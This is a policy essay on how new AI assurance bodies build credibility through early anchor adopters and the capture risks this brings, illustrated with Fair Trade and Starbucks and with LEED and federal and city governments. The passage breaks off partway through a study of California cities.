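# How new AI assurance bodies win credibility through their first major adopters

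## The adoption problem facing every new certification body

AI assurance means checking AI systems, and the companies that build or use them, so that outsiders can rely on those companies' claims about safety, security or performance. An assurance body writes the criteria for these checks, carries out the checks, or does both. The field is young and growing fast. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies sell AI assurance in Britain, and the quality of their services is unclear.

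A new assurance body struggles to get started because companies will not pay for a certificate that customers ignore, while customers will not ask for one that few companies hold. Many bodies try to solve this by first recruiting a few large, well-known adopters. Those adopters give the body credibility, but they also gain influence over it because it badly needs them. Older schemes for coffee, green buildings, payment cards and data security faced the same problem, so they offer some evidence on how much harm this influence does.

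### Who does what

Someone has to write the criteria that a company or product is checked against. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, calls the organisation that develops and maintains a scheme its owner. Regulators, trade associations, purchasing agencies, consumer groups and certifiers themselves can all own schemes.

An auditor gathers evidence on whether the company meets the criteria, and a certifier uses that evidence to decide whether to issue the certificate. Often one firm does both jobs. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) separates them, giving the example of a consulting firm that assesses an AI system and a government agency that then certifies it. An accreditor checks that auditors and certifiers are competent and impartial. The audited company applies for the certificate and,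 under the common arrangement known as auditee-pays, chooses and pays the firm that checks it. The buyer relies on the result without having seen the evidence, and insurers, investors and regulators can do the same.

Certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, involves all of these roles. Two international standards organisations publish the criteria, and private firms audit and certify companies against them. Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for those firms. SOC 2, the security scheme that AI bodies like to cite as their model, produces an attestation report instead of a certificate. The report is an auditor's signed opinion on a company's claims.

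A young assurance body often fills several of these roles at once. If it writes the criteria, audits against them and has no accreditor above it, only its customers can discipline it, and some of them are the companies it audits.

### Why buyers want a certificate at all

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars to explain what goes wrong when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose owners hold cars whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so for every car there is a price that would leave both better off. But buyers can see only the price, not the quality. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, and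 nobody will pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because the better of the remaining cars then leave the market too. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at only three quarters of *p*, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as institutions that counteract this. Certification is another. It suits qualities that buyers cannot check even after the purchase. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes", and their AI examples include how extensively a developer tested a system and whether the developer followed its own ethical principles while building it. They distinguish these from "credence attributes" such as bias, which outsiders can detect, but only through many observations or at great cost.

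AI buyers seem to be in a similar position. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to companies' adoption of AI, and notes that some suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An unlimited indemnity is an extreme form of Akerlof's guarantee. Small suppliers mostly cannot afford to offer one, as large suppliers can, which leaves a role for certificates.

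A buyer who cannot judge an AI system probably cannot judge its auditor either. The UK government cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. Akerlof, writing about schools as certifiers of talent, said that the certifying establishment "must be credible". He also warned that private institutions of this sort can concentrate power, with bad effects of their own.

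### The problem in numbers

In an invented example, a market has 100 vendors and 100 buyers. A certificate costs a vendor $40,000, including fees, staff time and any changes needed to pass. It earns the vendor $1,000 for each buyer that asks for it. Buyers ask for it only once 20 vendors hold it, because if they insisted earlier they would have very few vendors to buy from. Cost also keeps firms away from real schemes. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, where the process takes six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the expense.

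If no vendors are certified, buyers don't ask for certificates, so a vendor that certifies alone spends $40,000 and gets nothing back. If all 100 vendors are certified, every buyer asks for a certificate, and each vendor takes in $100,000, or $60,000 after the cost of certification. A vendor that gave up its certificate would save $40,000 but lose the $100,000. Economists call both situations equilibria because no vendor gains by changing course alone. Every vendor would be $60,000 better off with full adoption than with none, but no vendor can get the market there by itself.

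When a famous vendor becomes the first to certify, the count goes from zero to one, and the next vendor would still lose $40,000 by certifying. Certifying the famous vendor free of charge would not change this for the other 99. Fame helps only if it changes the buyers' rule, for instance because they treat one respected name as equal to 20 obscure ones. A body that announces a prestigious first customer is betting that fame will have this effect, and it may be wrong.

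If 20 vendors certify together, all 100 buyers start asking for certification, each of the 20 clears $60,000, and each of the other 80 vendors then gains by joining. The difficulty is getting 20 companies to certify at the same time. The body could promise to cover each vendor's costs unless at least 20 certify. Vendors that believe the promise have nothing to lose, and the body pays nothing if enough of them certify. If only 19 do, the body owes $760,000, which is more than most new organisations can risk.

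A single large buyer can have the same effect as the bloc. Suppose one of the 100 buyers is instead a company whose business is worth $50,000 to every vendor, and it demands the certificate from the first day. Each vendor then nets $10,000 by certifying, even if no other buyer ever asks. All 100 vendors certify, which passes the threshold of 20, and the remaining 99 buyers begin to ask as well. Unlike the members of the bloc, each vendor can decide alone, because zero adoption is no longer an equilibrium.

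| Situation | Certified vendors | Buyers asking | Result for each certified vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One famous vendor certifies | 1 | 0 | loses $40,000 |
| Bloc one short of the threshold | 19 | 0 | loses $40,000 |
| Bloc of 20 | 20 | 100 | gains $60,000 |
| Full adoption | 100 | 100 | gains $60,000 |
| Large buyer asks, first vendor responds | 1 | 1 | gains $10,000 |
| Large buyer asks, market has tipped | 100 | 100 | gains $109,000 |

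The certification body can survive losing its anchors once the market has tipped. If the original 20 vendors dropped out, 80 would still hold the certificate and buyers would still ask for it. If the large buyer disappeared, the other 99 buyers would still bring each vendor $99,000. So the body depends most on its anchors at the beginning, which is also when it settles its criteria. Concessions it makes then can remain in place after it no longer needs the anchors.

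### The temptation to ease the criteria

If the body drops its hardest requirements and the cost of a certificate falls to $15,000, a lone vendor still loses money, so the circle remains, but it is easier to break. A single buyer worth $16,000 to each vendor can now tip the market. So can 16 ordinary buyers who ask from the start, compared with 41 under the strict criteria. The most the body could owe on its promise to a bloc falls from $760,000 to $285,000. After the tip, each vendor clears $85,000, more than under the strict criteria. A body with little money and a board asking how many certificates it has issued would be strongly tempted to lower its requirements.

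The loss comes later, because careless vendors can now pass and buyers learn less from the certificate. Akerlof's problem then returns among the certified vendors, since the careful ones share a reputation with the careless ones and earn nothing extra for their care. Suppose buyers notice, and the certificate's value falls from $1,000 to $300 per buyer. Vendors still take in $30,000 against a cost of $15,000, so they keep renewing, and the body's count of certificates looks healthy. They start to leave only when the value falls below $150 per buyer, so a weak certificate can survive for a long time with little trust from buyers. But the body can no longer go back to the strict criteria, because each vendor would pay $40,000 to earn $30,000 until buyers regained their trust.

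A lower price does not prove weaker criteria, because a body might have automated part of the audit or cut paperwork. Cihon and colleagues warn that an onerous assessment can drive away companies that would have passed. It is important to establish whether the body saved money by simplifying the process or by relaxing its requirements.

### Anchors and founding partners

An anchor adopter is an early adopter large or respected enough that its choice leads others to adopt. One of the three kinds is a certified company, which is an anchor on the vendors' side. It probably needs other vendors to get certified too, unless its reputation is strong enough to influence buyers by itself.

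A demanding buyer makes the certificate a condition of doing business. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give Walmart and Apple as examples of corporations whose purchasing rules closely govern their suppliers' labour conditions, environmental record and product quality. Some early signs of such demand have appeared in AI. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors now require assurance evidence in their due diligence, and procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. techUK is a trade body with a role in the government's assurance consortium, so it has an incentive to be optimistic about demand.

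A government can be an anchor in more ways than a company can. It can act as a buyer, certify its own operations, or pass a law that makes certification compulsory for vendors. Moreira Tomei and colleagues call the US military the world's largest single customer and put its annual budget at $916 billion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to require audits before they buy AI services for fields such as health and defence. They concede that this would leave gaps, because some frontier developers do not sell to governments and a few barely sell to anyone.

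Anchors can expect favourable terms. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, studied businesses such as payment cards and video game consoles that must attract two groups, each of which cares about the presence of the other. In their model, a platform with "marquee" buyers, whom sellers especially value, charges sellers more and buyers less. American Express could charge shops high fees because shops wanted its corporate cardholders, and the hosts of social events let celebrities in free or even pay them to come. An assurance body can likewise attract an anchor by waiving a fee. It can also waive one of its certification requirements, but that harms every buyer who relies on the certificate, whereas waiving a fee only reduces the body's own income.

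A founding partner is an anchor adopter that also helps create, fund or govern the scheme, or write its criteria. The two roles are separate. A company can be the first to certify without having any say in the rules, and a large buyer can help write rules that it will never have to meet. The second arrangement is probably safer because the buyer bears the consequences of weak rules, although it may pay too little attention to its suppliers' costs. The conflict of interest is greatest when a founding partner expects to be audited itself.

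### Capture, weak criteria and four routes to harm

A certification scheme's rules can go wrong through capture or weak criteria, and people often treat the two as one problem. Capture means that a scheme's decisions are steered toward the interests of the companies it checks or depends on. Criteria are weak when a company can meet them without delivering what buyers take the certificate to promise. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot safety standard that covers the electrical cord but ignores the heating element. An honest committee could write that standard by oversight. It could easily do worse in AI, because the technical standards are unfinished and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months.

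Founding partners might also capture a certification body through strict criteria, by favouring requirements too expensive for smaller rivals to meet. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that the cost of complying with American defence procurement rules already keeps some firms out of that market. So neither gaps in the criteria nor their strictness is enough to show whether a body has been captured.

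Auditing can also fail, so that a company holds the certificate without meeting the criteria. Cihon and colleagues call this "symbol-substance decoupling". They use "means-ends decoupling" for weak criteria, where a company meets every requirement but the certification still doesn't achieve its purpose. Better auditing fixes only the first problem.

A founding partner could bring about any of these by four routes, and each would leave different traces.

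A company that helps draft requirements will tend to write down what it already does. The best evidence of this is the sequence of drafts, with comments and votes, which shows which requirements were removed and who objected to them. Later incidents can then be checked against the removed requirements to see whether any would have been covered. A founding partner passing its first audit without changing anything is also suspicious, but the body may have recruited that company because it was ahead of the others. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues, which had the resources to do so, adopted criteria more substantively. Large first adopters may therefore make a scheme look good for reasons unrelated to their influence on it.

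A certificate can be based on excellent criteria and still cover very little of a company. The company might submit one product and advertise the certificate as if it covered the whole firm, or submit a model and leave out the people and computers around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations meet their commitments "in form but not in substance". They want each audit report to list what the auditor excluded and why, including any refusal of access. Outsiders can then compare the audited scope with what the company sells and where its failures occur. If founding partners get narrower scopes than similar later applicants, that suggests favouritism. If every applicant gets a narrow scope, the scheme itself is probably weak.

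A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Making the fee independent of the verdict does not solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings. Signs of this problem would include pass rates that differ between auditors with similar clients, and companies that change auditor after a bad report. A more direct test is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Of the ways an audit can become biased, this one has the best experimental evidence, from studies that changed who pays the auditor.

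A certification body that gets most of its income from one client, and would close without it, will hesitate to fail that client. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, report that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once that client provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. If all clients pay equal fees, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Few companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that the limit for auditors of these companies may have to be higher.

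A limit on the share of income from each client can also miss the danger. In the worked example, with equal fees, each of the 20 pioneers supplies only 5% of the body's first income, well within either limit, but together they supply all of it. Someone looking for evidence of harm by this route would start with the body's accounts, broken down by client, then check whether it gives large and small payers the same penalty for the same failure and whether it softens its rules shortly before the largest contracts come up for renewal.

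## Fair Trade coffee and the agreement with Starbucks

Fair Trade is a labelling scheme meant to assure shoppers in rich countries that farmers in poorer ones received a fair price. Coffee is its largest product. In April 2000 Starbucks agreed to sell Fair Trade coffee in more than 2,000 American shops, which gave a young certifier a famous customer. Starbucks was an anchor adopter but not a founding partner, because others had written the criteria years earlier. Any influence it had probably came from how much the certifier wanted its business.

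### The price rules and who paid for them

The Fair Trade label began in the Netherlands in 1988, when coffee prices were low. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) reports that a church-based organisation created it and named it Max Havelaar, after a fictional character who opposed the exploitation of coffee pickers in the Dutch colonies. Groups in other European countries and in North America copied the idea. In 1997 the national labelling organisations formed an umbrella body, now called Fairtrade International, which sets the criteria. The American member, TransFair USA, started in 1998 under Paul Rice, who had earlier run a cooperative of almost 3,000 small coffee farmers in Nicaragua.

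A buyer of Fair Trade coffee must pay a minimum price or the market price, whichever is higher, plus a premium. Until 2007 the minimum for Central American coffee was $1.21 a pound and the premium was 5 cents. In the slump of 2001 to 2003, the market price averaged 61 cents, so a buyer owed $1.26, about twice the market price. At a market price of $1.50, the buyer would have owed $1.55, so the label would have made little difference to the price. The premium goes to the farmers' cooperative, whose members vote on how to spend it, for example on a school, a clinic or better processing equipment.

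For coffee, only democratically run cooperatives of small farmers could join Fair Trade. A critical 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review traces this rule to Rice's years in Nicaragua and his belief that small farmers can bargain only as a group. The rule shut out private estates, even those that paid their workers well and built clinics for them.

TransFair got most of its income from fees paid by the companies that sold the coffee. The same article puts the fee at 10 cents a pound and TransFair's 2009 budget at $10 million, 70% of it from fees. At the full rate, that year's American volume would have produced nearly $11 million in fees rather than $7 million. Large buyers may have paid less, as Rochet and Tirole's model of marquee customers would predict, or the two figures may count different things. Either way, TransFair earned more when its licensees sold more, and it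 earned nothing from a company it turned away. Inspections of farmers were free until 2004, when the inspection company, FLO-CERT, became independent and producer organisations had to start paying separate fees for them.

### The agreement of April 2000

Global Exchange, a human rights group in San Francisco, wanted Starbucks to carry Fair Trade coffee. In *Justice and Java* (2000), the campaigners said they chose the company because it was the largest speciality coffee retailer, with a fifth of all American cafés. The campaign's leader, Deborah James, gave another reason in Gallander's *Interview with Deborah James, Fair Trade Director at Global Exchange* (2002). Starbucks advertised itself as socially responsible, which she thought left it open to exposure.

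James's group sent its demands in November 1999. By James's account, a television report in February 2000 showed children as young as eight working on Guatemalan plantations, some of which supplied Starbucks. Global Exchange demonstrated outside a San Francisco shop the next day and then raised the matter at the annual shareholder meeting. Starbucks replied that it was looking into Fair Trade coffee but would promise nothing. A couple of days later it announced a purchase of 75,000 pounds. James thought this far too little for a company of that size, although it nearly matched the 76,059 pounds of Fair Trade coffee sold in the entire United States in 1998.

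Global Exchange then planned demonstrations in about 30 cities for 13 April. On 10 April Starbucks and TransFair announced their agreement, and the organisers turned the protests into victory celebrations. But Salon (2000) reported that the several dozen people who turned up were not satisfied, and that many still carried burlap sacks to symbolise oppressed farmers.

Starbucks and TransFair USA (2000) jointly announced that Starbucks would sell Fair Trade coffee under TransFair's label in over 2,000 shops and on its website. Starbucks would produce educational material about the coffee, and the two organisations would review the results after a year. Starbucks did not commit to a quantity or a share of its purchases, but said it would buy enough "to meet growing consumer demand". Utne Reader's *A Cuppa Justice* adds that every shop selling whole beans would stock Fair Trade beans, and that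 staff would brew the coffee for customers who asked.

These terms let Starbucks control the demand it had promised to meet. Customers buying a cup of coffee will rarely ask for a special brew, so a shop that keeps the labelled coffee in bags on a shelf will not need much of it. Fridell (2006), in *International Solidarity in the Era of Neo-liberalism*, reports that Starbucks imported 1.1 million pounds of Fair Trade coffee in its 2002 financial year. This was 68% more than the year before, but only 1% or 2% of its total coffee imports.

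It is harder to establish whether TransFair waived a minimum purchase share to recruit Starbucks. The announcement contained no minimum, which is consistent with TransFair having dropped such a rule or never having had one. Two years after the agreement, Global Exchange's Fair Trade coordinator told Iozzi (2002) that the group wanted Starbucks to convert at least 5% of its coffee, or roughly 3 to 5 million pounds a year by Fridell's numbers. This was a campaign demand, and it does not show that TransFair held other roasters to the same share. The agreement was certainly lenient, but the evidence does not show that it was an exception to TransFair's rules.

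The campaigners had contributed to this leniency. James told Gallander that their main demand in 2000 was for Fair Trade coffee in every shop, permanently, because a company can heavily publicize a small trial and then end it. Starbucks could meet that demand while buying very little Fair Trade coffee. A year later, according to Democracy Now!'s *Today Is Boycott Starbucks Day*, activists protested in over 100 American cities, partly because Starbucks would not brew Fair Trade coffee or seriously promote it. By April 2002 it had agreed to brew it once a month, while Global Exchange was asking for once a week.

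### Growth after the agreement

The American market for Fair Trade coffee grew from 76,059 pounds in 1998 to about 110 million pounds in 2009. Worldwide sales rose from 12,000 tonnes in 2000 to 123,200 tonnes in 2010, though Fair Trade coffee was only 1.8% of coffee exports in 2009.

Starbucks's own early purchases explain little of this growth. The 1.1 million pounds it bought in 2002 equal 1% of the American Fair Trade volume in 2009. TransFair was also new in 1998, so almost any scheme that survived would show rapid growth from that base. If Starbucks mattered a great deal in the early years, it was probably by making the label familiar to shoppers and respectable to other companies. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the American market would have developed if Starbucks had refused.

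There are signs that sellers without the label did come under pressure. Whole Foods Market at first rejected Fair Trade coffee, then began to buy it because customers asked for it. Jeff Teter, who ran the chain's coffee business, complained to the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Rice had persuaded "a small group of vocal and active consumers" to suspect any seller without the label. Teter said his company had treated growers well for years before TransFair existed. For a new certification body, such a complaint from a company that has not yet signed up would be a good sign, because it suggests that some customers have come to expect the label.

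### Nestlé and the split of 2011

A similar dispute followed in Britain in October 2005, when Nestlé launched Partners' Blend, an instant coffee with the Fairtrade mark. Many British campaigners were boycotting Nestlé at the time over its marketing of baby milk. The mark applied only to this product. As with Starbucks, supporters could point out that a huge company had accepted the minimum price, and critics that the scheme covered little of its coffee.

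In September 2011 TransFair, by then renamed Fair Trade USA, announced that it would leave Fairtrade International and begin to certify coffee from plantations. The international criteria already allowed commercial farms with hired workers for some other products, but only small farmers' cooperatives for coffee. Fair Trade USA kept the same price rules when it left. It said it wanted to extend the benefits of Fair Trade to millions more farmers and workers. The decision divided American coffee companies.

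The change made it easier for large roasters to get the label. A company that bought from estates could now get it for coffee from its existing suppliers, instead of having to find cooperatives and build relationships with them. Starbucks had long told campaigners that it could not find enough Fair Trade coffee, which James dismissed as an excuse.

### Did the companies dilute the label?

The sociologist Daniel Jaffee sees these events as parts of one process. Jaffee (2012) traces the movement's relationship with large coffee companies, chiefly Starbucks and Nestlé, using interviews with people from across the movement, documents and press coverage. He argues that a movement whose main tool is a label is open to a particular kind of takeover, in which companies join the label, become important to it, and press for easier standards until it no longer requires the change that the movement wanted.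 He still thinks Fair Trade partly succeeded in bringing moral considerations into trade.

An assurance body that depends on one adopter for money could become less rigorous. *Starbucks-NGO Partnerships* (Cebrián Aranda, 2015) quotes figures from *Fair Trade Standards, Corporate Participation, and Social Movement Responses* (Jaffee, 2010), a study of the United States. Licence fees made up 67% of TransFair's revenue in 2008, and Starbucks alone accounted for 17% of its operating budget. If the budget and the revenue were about equal, Starbucks was paying about a quarter of all licence fees. That is well above the 10% or 15% warning level that Brundage and colleagues describe, and Jaffee doubted that TransFair could remain rigorous.

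The same figure also supports the defence. If TransFair's budget in 2008 was close to the $10 million of 2009, Starbucks's share was about $1.7 million. At 10 cents a pound, that is the fee on 17 million pounds of coffee, some fifteen times what the company had bought in 2002. This rough estimate suggests that Starbucks's purchases grew from a token amount to a substantial one. A strict minimum in 2000 might have kept Starbucks out and lost those sales. *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement*, a review of the movement's strategy, similarly concludes that working with mainstream companies can change what consumers buy much faster than building separate supply chains, but risks lowering standards.

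Whether standards fell after Starbucks joined depends on the standard. The rules on what farmers received did not weaken. Fairtrade International doubled the premium to 10 cents in 2007 and raised the minimum price to $1.25 in 2008, then in 2011 raised the premium to 20 cents and the minimum price to $1.40. The minimum had been $1.21 for over a decade before the 2008 increase, so inflation had reduced its real value, but the increases fit poorly with the idea that large buyers were steadily weakening the criteria. Because an international body set these prices, they were also somewhat removed from any pressure Starbucks could put on TransFair.

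Jaffee's argument is stronger on what the label required of companies. A roaster could put it on 1% of its coffee and present itself as a supporter of Fair Trade. This is the problem of narrow scope, one of the four ways an anchor can do harm. Fridell points out that the criteria also did not cover how a buying company treated its own staff. Starbucks was resisting a union in its Vancouver shops while it sold coffee whose growers had to organise democratically. Fridell thinks conventional companies would never have joined if the same demands had applied to them. But the movement had left this gap in the criteria before Starbucks joined, as a concession to large companies in general, which it hoped to attract.

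TransFair's admission of plantations in 2011 is the clearest case of it loosening a central rule. The change came eleven years after the Starbucks agreement and suited the large roasters whose fees TransFair depended on. It is consistent with capture, but also with a sincere change of mind, because Rice had already conceded that the benefits of Fair Trade did not reach migrant labourers and said that he wanted to expand the model to serve them. The fee figures show only that TransFair had a motive to please its largest customers. Drafts, board minutes or letters from licensees might show which explanation is right.

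### What farmers gained

The defence of large buyers depends on more sales bringing farmers more money. Two economic studies cast doubt on how far this happens, for reasons that have little to do with Starbucks.

De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, used records from 1997 to 2009 of an association of about 100 coffee cooperatives in Guatemala. High-quality coffee sells for more anyway, so simply comparing Fair Trade and ordinary prices could mislead. The association sometimes sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and part on the ordinary market, which let the economists compare prices for identical coffee. They found that buyers followed the Fair Trade rules. In the slump of 2001 to 2003, Fair Trade coffee sold for roughly 60 cents a pound more than ordinary coffee.

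The association could sell only 13% to 28% of its coffee as Fair Trade in any year, though all of it was certified. Any cooperative that met the criteria could join, and nobody limited the total. Eligible small farmers could grow about seven times as much coffee as the Fair Trade market bought. The local certifiers earned a fee for each certification, so they had no reason to certify fewer cooperatives.

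De Janvry and colleagues express the result in a short formula. Let *s* be the share of certified coffee that sells as Fair Trade, *g* the extra price per pound on that coffee, and *c* the cost of certification per pound. A farmer's net gain on each certified pound is then

*s* × *g* − *c*

As long as the expected gain from certification is positive, more cooperatives have a reason to certify. Each newcomer competes for the same buyers, which lowers *s*, the share of certified coffee sold as Fair Trade, until the expected gain is zero. Certification cost about 3 cents a pound, so with an extra price of 10 cents a pound, farmers break even when they can sell 30% of their coffee as Fair Trade. From individual sales in periods when the minimum price had no effect, the economists estimated the share at 31.6%, close to what the formula predicts.

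Farmers have to decide on certification before they know the market price, so they gain from it when prices are low and lose when prices are high. Spread over all the certified coffee, the extra 60 cents of 2001 to 2003 came to only 10.4 cents a pound. From 2005 to 2009, when market prices were high, farmers lost 1.2 cents a pound after paying for certification. Over all thirteen years they gained 2.5 cents a pound, which for a typical grower meant between $20 and $50 a year, depending on how much the cooperative passed on.

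Free entry to Fair Trade would affect the case for the Starbucks agreement. A large new buyer lets certified farmers sell a larger share of their coffee as Fair Trade, so they gain at first. If entry is free, though, the higher share attracts more cooperatives until the advantage is gone. The extra sales would then spread the scheme to more farmers without leaving each of them much better off. A minimum purchase share for roasters would have had the same weakness, so Jaffee's critics and his allies may both have overrated the importance of the size of Starbucks's order.

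The results from Costa Rica are somewhat more favorable. Dragusanu and colleagues followed all 329 of the country's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. Mills that seek certification may differ from others in ways that also affect their income, and managers told the researchers that Fair Trade was often a last resort for producers who had trouble selling their coffee. The economists therefore compared each mill with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all mills in a given year. They found that certified mills had higher prices and revenues when the market price fell below the Fair Trade minimum, and were also less likely to close. But for every cent by which the Fair Trade price exceeded the ordinary one, certified mills received only 0.11 cents more on average, which implies that they sold about 11% of their eligible coffee under the label, an even lower share than in Guatemala.

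The researchers then used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to see who got the money. They compared districts with no Fair Trade exports to districts with an average level.

| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners | 33% | up 2.2% |
| Unskilled workers, such as pickers | 61% | no detectable effect |
| Intermediaries, such as transporters and traders | 6% | down 2.6% |

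Most of the farm owners' gain came from the minimum price. About a tenth came from intermediaries, whose work the cooperatives had partly taken over. Intermediaries earned about 40% more than owners, so the scheme moved some money from richer people to poorer ones. The researchers found no benefit for people in the same districts who worked outside coffee, and no increase in school enrolment, though cooperatives often spent the premium on schools and scholarships. These are short-term effects, and steadier relationships with buyers or easier credit might help farmers over a longer period in ways the study could not detect.

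The poorest and largest group gained nothing measurable. In the April 2000 announcement, TransFair had guaranteed that farmers who grew Fair Trade coffee "have received a decent living wage". Yet an inspector could confirm that a cooperative met every criterion, and a buyer could pay everything it owed, while most of the people who picked the coffee earned what they would have earned anyway. The criteria were weak, and capture by Starbucks cannot explain this, because the international system set both the price rules and the policy of open admission for new cooperatives.

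The findings also support Rice's complaint that the cooperative model missed hired workers, which bears on the decision to admit plantations. But they do not show that certifying plantations would help those workers, and Dragusanu and colleagues cite research in Uganda and Ethiopia that found no Fair Trade wage premium. There was also no general shortage of certified coffee for plantations to fill. If plantations sold to the same buyers, small farmers would have to share a market that already took only a fraction of their crop.

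The two systems were still separate in 2025, with rival labels on American shelves. Fairtrade International had raised its minimum price for the main type of Arabica coffee to $1.80 a pound in 2023, but in February 2025 the market price in New York passed $4. At such prices the minimum has no effect, and a farmer's gain is the premium on the part of the crop sold under the label, minus the cost of certification.

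## LEED and the governments that certified their buildings first

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is an American certification for buildings designed to do less harm to the environment. The US Green Building Council (USGBC), a non-profit, owns the scheme. LEED's most important early adopters were governments, which certified their own offices and courthouses. Economists have measured how some of those governments affected private demand for certification, which nobody could do for Starbucks.

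### Points, levels and votes

A building must first meet certain prerequisites. It then earns points for design features or environmental performance. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) lists eight categories of points, including water, energy, materials and indoor air. Since 2009, a new building has needed 40 out of 110 points for the Certified level, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum.

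Developers can mostly choose which points to pursue, and some, such as adding a bike rack, are much cheaper than others, such as cleaning up a contaminated site. At the time of the study, USGBC charged about $500 to register a project and $2,000 to certify it. The extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project of 50,000 square feet. Several studies found that certified buildings charged 3% to 5% more rent. If a 50,000-square-foot building normally rented for $20 a square foot, a 3% premium would bring in an extra $30,000 a year, which would cover the design work and paperwork in the first year but not any extra construction costs.

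USGBC's members vote on LEED's criteria. According to the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings, they include architects, building owners, government agencies, insurers and manufacturers of building products. A manufacturer can therefore vote on a rule that decides whether its own product earns points. For the latest version, LEED v5, committees first agreed on a text, and then all member organisations and their employees could vote. Approval required more than 50%, according to *LEED v5 is ready for ratification* (2025) by CAGBC, USGBC's Canadian counterpart.

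A sister organisation, Green Business Certification Inc., checks the buildings, and the developer pays for the check. The same person is president of both organisations. LEED puts its criteria to a broad vote, but there is little separation between the organisation that writes them and the one that applies them.

### The pilot and California's objection

In 1992 the developer David Gottfried started a green building subcommittee at ASTM, a long-established standards organisation. By the end of that year he was already working on a separate council because, as he told BuildingGreen for *LEED's Distant Origins*, "The process at ASTM was so slow." That council, the U.S. Green Building Council (USGBC), held its first meeting in April 1993 and later created LEED.

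The US Green Building Council (USGBC) released version 1.0 of LEED in August 1998 and asked for pilot projects. The US Department of Energy paid to administer them, so a government helped pay to recruit the first adopters. On 30 March 2000, at a summit for federal agencies, USGBC presented the first twelve certified buildings. It gave them no scores or levels because the pilot was partly a test of the criteria.

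USGBC had planned to launch version 2.0 at the same event, but one of its members, the California Energy Commission, had objected during the ballot. BuildingGreen's *LEED Pioneer Buildings Announced* (2000) explains that the energy prerequisite was no stricter than California's building code, so any legal new building in the state would have met it. The commission wanted a stricter one. USGBC's rules required it to address every member's concerns, and it postponed the launch to May.

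The commission was a founding partner in that it helped write the criteria, and it used its position to push for stricter ones. It was also a regulator, with no product to sell and its own energy code to defend. Finding a prerequisite that had no effect in the country's most populous state was well worth the delay of about six weeks.

### The federal landlord

The General Services Administration (GSA) provides buildings for the civilian part of the federal government. Gonchar (2025), in *A Reshuffling of Priorities at the GSA Rattles Architects*, calls it the nation's largest landlord, with about 8,800 owned or leased properties, and credits it with helping to establish LEED in the public and private sectors. In 2001 it became the first federal agency to join USGBC. As a member, it could vote on the criteria its own buildings had to meet to be certified.

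In 2003 GSA began requiring certification for its major building projects. An earlier edition of its building standards, reproduced in GSA's *1.6 Environmental*, stated that projects "must be certified" but only encouraged them to reach Silver, although later accounts often say that GSA required Silver. In 2010 it began requiring Gold for new federal buildings and major renovations, including those already in design. Architectural Record's *LEED Gold Now Required for Federal Buildings* reported that new buildings of more than 10,000 square feet that GSA leased from private owners still needed only Silver.

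LEED was growing quickly before the 2003 rule. By September 2002 there were 23 certified projects, and another 475 had registered, meaning their developers had declared an intention to certify. USGBC had over 1,800 members. GSA's own buildings added little to the count. Its *Sustainability Matters* (2008) mentions 24 LEED-rated buildings in six years. *Ever Greener*, which Kriss wrote as a USGBC employee, later put the federal total at more than 1,500 certified projects, with over 4,000 more registered. By January 2025, according to a presentation by Jernigan, also of USGBC, there were over 123,000 certified projects worldwide.

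GSA had less power over other agencies than its role suggests. A 2007 law required it to recommend a rating system for all federal agencies, and DOE was supposed to turn the recommendation into policy. BuildingGreen's *Sustainable Federal Buildings* found in 2013 that DOE had never done so, which left agencies free to do as they liked. The military owned more than half of the federal building stock and had its own rules, which accepted LEED "or equivalent".

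If GSA helped LEED spread, its example and the architects and builders who had to learn the system to work for it probably mattered more than the number of its buildings. Simcoe and Toffel tried to measure this indirect influence, using cities instead of the federal government.

### What city rules did to private building

Many American cities passed rules that required LEED for public buildings only. Simcoe and Toffel studied 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008 to see whether private developers in cities with such rules then used LEED more. They counted private buildings registered for LEED and local professionals, such as architects and contractors, who had passed USGBC's exam.

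Cities with such rules were larger, richer, better educated and more environmentally minded than the rest, so developers there might have chosen LEED anyway. To account for this, the economists grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of environmental concern. They compared cities with a rule only to cities without one in the same group. They discarded cities that had no close match in the state, which removed Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose. They also left out seven cities whose rules covered private buildings as well.

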